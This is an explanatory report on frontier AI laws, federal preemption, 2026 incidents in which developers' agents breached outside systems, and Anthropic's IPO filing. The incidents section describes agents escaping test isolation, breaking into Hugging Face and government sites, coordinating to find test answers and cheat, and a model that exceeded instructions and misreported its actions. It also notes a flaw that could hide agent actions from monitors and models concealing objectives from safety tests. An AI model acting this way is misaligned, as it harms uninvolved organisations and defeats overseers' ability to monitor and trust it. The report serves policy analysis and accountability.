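The state fines are tiny for the richest developers. Anthropic, for example, earned about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the hospital example, if news of the death would cost the developer 1% of its annual sales, or $20 million, a company that looked only at profit would risk $3 million in state fines rather than report it. The EU's maximum fine is $60 million, so if the Commission had at least a one-in-three chance of finding out and imposed the full amount, the expected fine would at least equal the lost sales.

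New York's legislature originally wanted much larger penalties, of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Under those limits, the developer's three failures could have cost it $70 million in New York alone. Being caught hiding a death would also hurt a company in court and with its customers. These consequences depend on somebody finding out, so the whistleblower sections may do more to deter concealment than the fines.

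The FLOP threshold can also miss dangerous models. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the states'. Yet V3 performed about as well as much more expensive American models of the time on many tests. Developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute, and they can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, which the threshold doesn't count.

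California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. A FLOP threshold is a decent first filter because a company can estimate the number before training starts, but can't know how dangerous a model will be until it has built it. Laws that use such a threshold also need a way to add smaller models that turn out to be dangerous, as the EU's law does.

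The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up that raised billions of dollars and trained an extremely capable model but sold nothing would not have to publish a framework in any of the three states, however dangerous its model was.

The most serious criticism is that a developer can obey the state laws and still be careless. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and a vague framework is easier to follow than a strict one. An Illinois auditor checks mainly whether the developer has complied with the law, and could approve a company that faithfully followed a weak framework. California's legislators wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but no section of SB 53 requires it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required it. New York's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the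 final version does not include that ban.

Disclosure has some value even without a safety standard. Courts deciding negligence cases need to know which precautions a careful developer takes, and published frameworks will help show this. If four developers isolate their agents during tests and a fifth doesn't, a hospital harmed by the fifth's agent has a much better case. Legislators would have found it hard to write a detailed standard when even Anthropic's thresholds proved too vague to apply. They could still have required reasonable care, as negligence law does, without listing every safeguard.

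The EU comes closer to a real safety duty, because Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and the Commission can order changes. But a developer that follows the Code sets its own level of acceptable risk, so how well the duty works depends largely on whether the AI Office has the staff and confidence to challenge a company's judgement.

These state laws also do little about harms from everyday use. For example, a person's death after months of conversations with a chatbot would be hard to describe as a loss of control over the model. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and can include a single death or serious harm to someone's health.

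### Cost, fragmentation and incumbents

Industry groups have the opposite complaint. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Because the estimate rests on his own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, it provides very little evidence about the cost of requiring a few developers to publish frameworks and report disasters.

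The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, argues that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That could well be true of laws on deepfakes or age checks, where states use different definitions. It is much less true of the frontier laws, because the three statutes share a threshold and most of their wording. A developer that reports within 72 hours will also meet the California deadline. The statutes' largest duties also don't apply to small businesses.

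The state frontier laws create some duplicate work, since a developer must file separate statements in New York and Illinois and report the same accident to several offices. All three states let a developer satisfy at least the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state accepts it. A good federal law could therefore remove most of the duplication without overriding the state laws.

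Incumbents probably gain a small advantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already publishing frameworks, so SB 53 required little new work from them. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a developer that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while Anthropic, at its October sales rate of $81 billion a year, would spend less than 0.01%. But training a model of this size costs far more than $5 million, so computing costs are a much bigger barrier to new competitors than compliance costs.

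### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law by passing a statute that conflicts with it or expressly replaces it, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

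An executive order can put pressure on state legislators, though it cannot repeal a state law. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that Republican Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier models was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports much like California's. It cleared a house committee without dissent, then died in the state senate. Fiefia unseated a state senator in June and plans to bring the bill back.

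In July, the Federal Trade Commission tried another route, asking for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The statement was aimed at laws like Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced that act with a weaker version in May, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

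Only Congress could settle the matter quickly. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state laws. Fiefia, one of them, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of areas such as fraud and children's safety online.

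Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that reverses much of this through "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

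A federal floor would probably protect Illinois's audits, but courts could still have trouble deciding which law is stricter. If Congress protected whistleblowers but gave developers 15 days to report an incident, its law would be stronger than New York's on the first point and weaker on the second. New York's 72-hour deadline would survive if courts compared the laws section by section, but it might not if they compared them as a whole.

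Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely. But their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Unless a court intervenes, large developers will have to obey the New York and Illinois laws from 1 January 2027.

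## When a company's own AI agents broke into other people's systems

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing entered other organisations' computers, apparently without injuring anyone. The owners of those computers had not agreed to take part in the experiments. The American state laws mostly do not require companies to report such accidents.

A developer has roughly the same duties to people whose systems its agents could break into as a laboratory has to its neighbours. It should keep its experiments contained, quickly tell the people affected if an agent gets out, help repair the damage, and stop work if it can't prevent another escape.

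### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, partly to decide which safeguards the models would need. The agents were supposed to stay on isolated machines, but they exploited flaws in OpenAI's research systems and then in those of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

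OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* give the main dates:

- **Late May:** a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after agents had knocked out an internal service. It repaired the service and resumed testing, but the leaders handling the incident did not know how much the agents were communicating.
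- **11–13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face published an account of the attack and said it had gone to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents were responsible.
- **19–20 July:** a security alert led OpenAI to discover the activity and connect it to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI had also let some agents work on a task for an extremely long time, and found that their behaviour got riskier as they went on. Most of the agents didn't need the attack even to cheat, because they already had answers that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted.

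Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other models, applications or software packages, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The company recovered more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.

OpenAI can fairly say that it had tested the isolated machines and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. No developer can find every such flaw in advance, so there is good reason to have a second line of defence. OpenAI already had two other safeguards that it did not use in these tests.

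One was the set of instructions and controls that surround a model in ChatGPT. In a test OpenAI designed after the attack, adding them could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the models lacked "the same type of safeguards" as its public products because they were undergoing internal tests. This is partly reasonable, because a company can't find out the worst a model can do if safeguards stop it.

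The other was monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Monitoring a model doesn't make it less capable, so the need for a realistic test doesn't explain why OpenAI left the monitors off. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack. Even so, customers using ChatGPT had more protection from OpenAI's models than strangers on the internet did.

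Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs, but says this is clearer in hindsight. The observation in late May is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI did not need hindsight to see that agents were using the internet without permission.

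### Medicare's statistics portal, June to September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its records for other incidents. In August it learned that an unreleased model had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month.

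The government therefore heard about the breach 84 days after it happened, and at least ten days after OpenAI found out. OpenAI said that the model had been searching for answers during an evaluation and had not accessed personal health records. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

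This was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did a worse job of notifying the victim. It told Hugging Face a day after making the connection. By then Hugging Face had already published its own account of the attack and was looking for the culprit, while nobody in Australia was looking for one.

### What OpenAI told the Australian parliament

According to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), Australia's parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August. The committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who began with an apology.

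Kwon said OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected organisations much sooner. It had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Asked why nobody had contacted ministers directly, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to speak to their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He agreed that this too was a mistake.

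A developer has much less reason to wait for the facts before privately warning a victim than before making a public announcement, where a wrong guess could cause panic or unfairly damage somebody's reputation. The victim holds much of the evidence, and organisations often delete old access logs, so the facts the developer is waiting for may be gone if it delays. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's e-mail. Victims who can't detect an intrusion can't protect themselves unless the developer tells them about it.

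Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, because criminals will use similar agents to break into systems deliberately. But if getting into the portal took little skill, OpenAI should have expected an agent with internet access to get into similar systems. Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

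Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even when it did not fully understand what had happened. He said the company was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and monitoring models in real time during training tests. He also said that the week before, this monitoring had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Even if both companies are sincere, a law would help because it would specify whom their staff should contact. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary notices and should have asked more people how to do it well.

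### How victims and the public found out

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its own models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during wrongly configured tests. The earliest break-in happened in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim heard from the developer | Who made it public first |
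|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | The victim, on 16 July |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, in late September |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the press report, according to employees | Unclear | The press, by 7 September |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | Anthropic, on 30 July |

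The German wiki case looks worst for OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over the site in events much like those that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The similarity made the incident important for judging whether the Hugging Face attack was a freak event, even if the harm to a wiki seems trivial.

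Anthropic did better on publication, since it told the public before the press did, but it was no better at noticing its breaches. It announced them more than three months after the first one, and nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's decision to publish on 16 July may have done more for disclosure than any company's policy, because OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their records afterwards.

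An outside tester may learn of an accident before the developer does. On 29 July Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reported that it had mistakenly connected a test to the internet. According to OpenAI, the invented name of the target in one exercise happened to match a real web address. The models had been instructed to break in and told they were offline, so it would be odd to call them disobedient. The owner of the real address still needed protection, and a developer that hires outside testers should check how they isolate their tests.

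By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. It sent notices first where its models might have got past security controls, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a website. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that the agents' activity had affected the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

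That number partly reflects how thoroughly OpenAI has searched its records, which was a search of about 50 petabytes of data. A developer that never searches will find no incidents to disclose. Orr told the Australian committee that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This is much better evidence than no report at all, though outsiders can't repeat the search.

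OpenAI publishes summaries of the incidents but usually withholds the victims' names. A victim may have good reason to want this, since publicity could attract other attackers before the weakness is fixed. But outsiders then can't ask the victim whether OpenAI's account is accurate or whether OpenAI notified it on time.

### Repair

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He did not plan to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Instead, he asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July.

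OpenAI partly met the first request in August, when it published a technical report and let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, conduct their own investigation. Other companies also learned from this what to watch for in their own tests. The $100 million is harder to justify as compensation, because it was probably far more than the attack cost Hugging Face. It would have been a modest penalty, since OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue was about $109 million a day.

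Most of the victims have much less bargaining power than Hugging Face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 organisations each spend $20,000 checking their systems after a notice from OpenAI. Together they lose $2 million, but none of them would sue OpenAI over $20,000. The owner of a small wiki may also have to clean up what OpenAI calls "agent spam", which is material that agents post on other people's sites. A developer of OpenAI's size could easily afford to pay such costs on request, without waiting for a lawsuit.

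The incidents also affected OpenAI's own users. On 25 September the company said that research agents had sent training and test data to outside services. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the data included users' images that agents had posted to hosting sites, and that OpenAI had removed these images.

The search for further incidents costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, or about 0.5% of its revenue, and uses around 7,000 specialised chips. Kwon said the share of the company's computing power used to make its models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". OpenAI gives up much more this way, because it could use the same chips to train better models or serve customers.

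### What the companies stopped

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training strengthens high-scoring behaviour. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The company spent the time securing its research systems and expanding its monitoring. It also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

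OpenAI says the work caused significant costs and research delays. But it kept working on customer products, according to another Fortune report (2026), so the pause cost it little immediate revenue. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, six days later.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Halting tests makes sense when they are reaching real organisations, but it is not always the safe choice, because a developer needs tests to find out what a model can do before releasing it.

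In September one of OpenAI's agents got out again. It was being trained in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but it reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

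OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October. It now trains these models without any internet access and says it will continue to do so until it has adequate safeguards.

A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

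In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Tests had shown that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, later said that the model did not refuse enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

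Such a model would have harmed customers first, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. It also still released a new mid-range model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of the price of its flagship. Even so, shelving an upgrade to the flagship a few weeks before launch is a real sacrifice for a company with close competitors.

### Did harm have to come first?

OpenAI already had monitoring software in May, and a team there had seen agents access the internet without permission. But the company required monitoring for all isolated tests of its strongest models only after the agents had attacked another company. That attack also prompted the search that found the Medicare breach. OpenAI promised immediate notice only after a government had complained about the delay.

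The decisions OpenAI made in September are better evidence of responsibility. It stopped training its best models after an agent had only reached a chatbot, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. Both decisions suggest that the company had learned something from July. It is hard to know how much was caution and how much was pressure, because by then senators and state attorneys general were asking questions and the press was reporting new incidents almost weekly. For bystanders, the motive matters less than whether the caution lasts once the attention fades.

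One of OpenAI's new rules could last after attention to the attack fades. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes stopping the default, so an engineer who is unsure does not have to persuade a manager to interrupt an expensive experiment. OpenAI has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In July, nearly two weeks passed between the first security incident and the alert that exposed the attack, and testing continued for most of that time.

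The September escape also shows the limits of a short pause. OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its defences when an agent got past them. Cutting off internet access entirely, as OpenAI did in October, is a more convincing remedy because it depends less on finding every flaw. But it makes training less realistic for models that customers will use online, so OpenAI will be under commercial pressure to restore access.

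### Investigations and lawsuits

Officials began asking questions soon after the attack on Hugging Face. In August, a coalition of 15 American states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

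Members of a US Senate homeland security subcommittee sent letters to Altman the following week, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Australia set up a task force and was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken Australian law.

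California became the first state to sue over the attack on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignoring warnings and misleading the public about its safety measures. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

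Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that he wants money and a court order against the practices he describes. The law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, though courts can count violations in ways that make the total far larger. A court order on how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests would probably matter more than the penalties.

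*Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account supports that claim, since it describes both the observation in May and the monitors that were not running. The state will find it harder to prove that growth was the reason, because the model responsible was for internal research, not a product with a launch date, and OpenAI could have been careless about the test for other reasons.

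OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's breaches give this some support. But the defence is weak, because a whole industry can be careless, and a problem that many developers knew about was easier to foresee. A few days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Google and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, asking a court to suspend further AI development.

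California also alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public. The state could cite many of these incidents only because OpenAI had looked for them, so another developer might conclude that it is safer not to search its records. A court or regulator could discourage this by penalizing developers much more heavily for incidents they hid or never looked for than for those they found and promptly reported.

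## What Anthropic told investors about safety and profit

Before a company can offer shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. Most of this document is a prospectus for potential investors, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. It filed the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October.

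Anthropic has completed its share sale, having set the price at $83 on 18 November, above its projected range of $70–78 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading (Libnanews, *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*). At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*). Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other business partners were also due to buy $26 billion of stock privately. OpenAI now expects to list in 2027.

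### Why a prospectus warns but does not promise

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Long lists of risks are normal, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and they protect the seller.

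Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a prospectus misstates an important fact or leaves out one that it should have included. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. The directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they show that they checked carefully.

Suppose Anthropic had known before the sale that its best model had a dangerous fault, and had misled buyers by leaving it out of the prospectus. If news of the fault then cut the share price from $83 to $50, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $37 billion on the 1.127 billion shares sold. If Anthropic had described the fault properly, they would have had little to sue over, even if releasing the model was reckless, because securities law punishes companies for hiding dangers from investors.

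A company's lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of but very little reason to promise that the company will prevent them, because a broken promise could give investors more grounds to sue. The SEC doesn't make up for the lack of such promises, because it checks what a company discloses and does not judge whether the business is safe.

A company may mislead investors if it warns that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's shareholders sue partly on that ground. Anthropic seems to have been careful to avoid this, since it admits in its first risk factor that its models have already misbehaved.

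### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges that people inside it share this concern. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), said in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to the State of AI.

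In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

The warning about testing may matter more than the one about extinction. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If a test that now catches nine in ten dangerous models caught only six in ten, four would pass instead of one, and the developer would see the same reassuring result for each one that passed. Safety frameworks and the auditors who check whether companies follow them depend on tests like this.

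Claude also writes much of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could damage that work or pass its flaws on to its successors. Anthropic warns that progress could outrun its "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". But as Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic is telling investors that this kind of self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

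Anthropic expects that people harmed by its models could sue it, and it may not be able to buy enough insurance. It doubts that even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. Weil wants courts to make developers pay for such uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. Anthropic also warns that a serious accident at another developer could bring a public backlash and strict new rules for all developers.

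Anthropic tells investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But it also warns that competition, departures of senior staff and rapid growth could pull it away from that mission and damage its culture, Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports. Both warnings are reasonable, and together they make it hard for a shareholder to complain later that Anthropic was too cautious or not cautious enough.

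### A loss that was mostly on paper

Anthropic reported about $16 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, about $72 billion of the loss came from revaluing debt that investors could exchange for shares.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion by selling notes that holders can exchange for 100 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the shares rise to $300, the notes are worth $30 billion. The company may then have to record a $20 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. When the holders take their shares, the debt disappears, and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

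So most of Anthropic's loss arose because investors thought the company had become more valuable. The same happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when revaluation accounted for more than $34 billion of a net loss of almost $42 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026). That year's operating loss, a better guide to how the business was doing, was just over $8 billion.

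Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. The public sale and the private placement would bring its cash to roughly $250 billion before fees. Its third-quarter costs were about $17.5 billion, so it could cover costs at that rate for more than three years with no revenue. Anthropic therefore does not need to rush out a model to cover its costs this winter.

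### The pressure from spending commitments

The pressure comes from Anthropic's spending commitments. Newmoney reports more than $800 billion for data centres and computing, and EconoTimes gives a later total of $895.4 billion for all commitments. Anthropic concedes that some of its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

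After spending all $250 billion of its cash, Anthropic would still need about $645 billion, or eight years of sales at October's rate, to meet its commitments. It can meet them only by growing quickly or raising more money. Since most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, growth depends on frequent releases.

If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year. If it delayed a model by six months, it would still owe $45 billion over that time, and some of its customers would move to a rival's newer model. It could easily afford a delay of six weeks, but might not be able to afford two years. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and although its cash is consistent with that promise, the size of its commitments is not.

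These sums overstate the problem somewhat. During a pause, Anthropic could use the computers to serve existing models or do safety research, and it might be able to resell some capacity. Several of its suppliers are investors in the company and would probably rather renegotiate than ruin it. But suppliers can sue if Anthropic breaks a contract, while Anthropic can rewrite most of its safety promises on its own.

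The share price adds to the pressure. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 19 times October's annualised sales, which makes sense only if they expect sales to grow enormously. Many employees also own shares, so the people who decide on a long delay could lose money from it.

### Who can choose safety over revenue

Anthropic has given three groups some power to resist this pressure.

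Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can turn down profitable business if they can plausibly argue that doing so helps shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation do not need that argument, because their duty to balance competing interests lets them openly accept lower profits to benefit people with no stake in the company.

The law does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest. A court will normally accept the balance they strike if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they usually need to own at least $2 million in shares to do so.

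The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the share gives them no claim on its profits. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

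The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. To stop a release, it would have to know that something was wrong and then persuade or replace its directors, perhaps in the few days before launch. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven could probably decide. Outside shareholders cannot outvote them, even if they all agree that Anthropic should stop delaying its models. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic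 warns the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

The founders can't be voted out, but they would still lose money if the share price fell. Financial Express lists each of them with more than 240 million ordinary shares, counting some options, so a 10% fall from the first day's closing price would cost each founder more than $2.3 billion on paper. Their control will end once most of them have gone. Their special share will then disappear, and Anthropic will elect only about a third of its directors each year, which makes a sudden takeover harder.

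Suppose testers want three more months with a new model, and the delay would cost $5 billion in sales. The board could agree to wait, and a shareholder who sued over it would almost certainly lose, because courts respect directors' judgement. That respect would also protect a decision to release the model on time, if the board had weighed the testers' concerns. The structure lets Anthropic's leaders be careful, but whether they are depends on their wanting to be, or on trustees noticing when they aren't.

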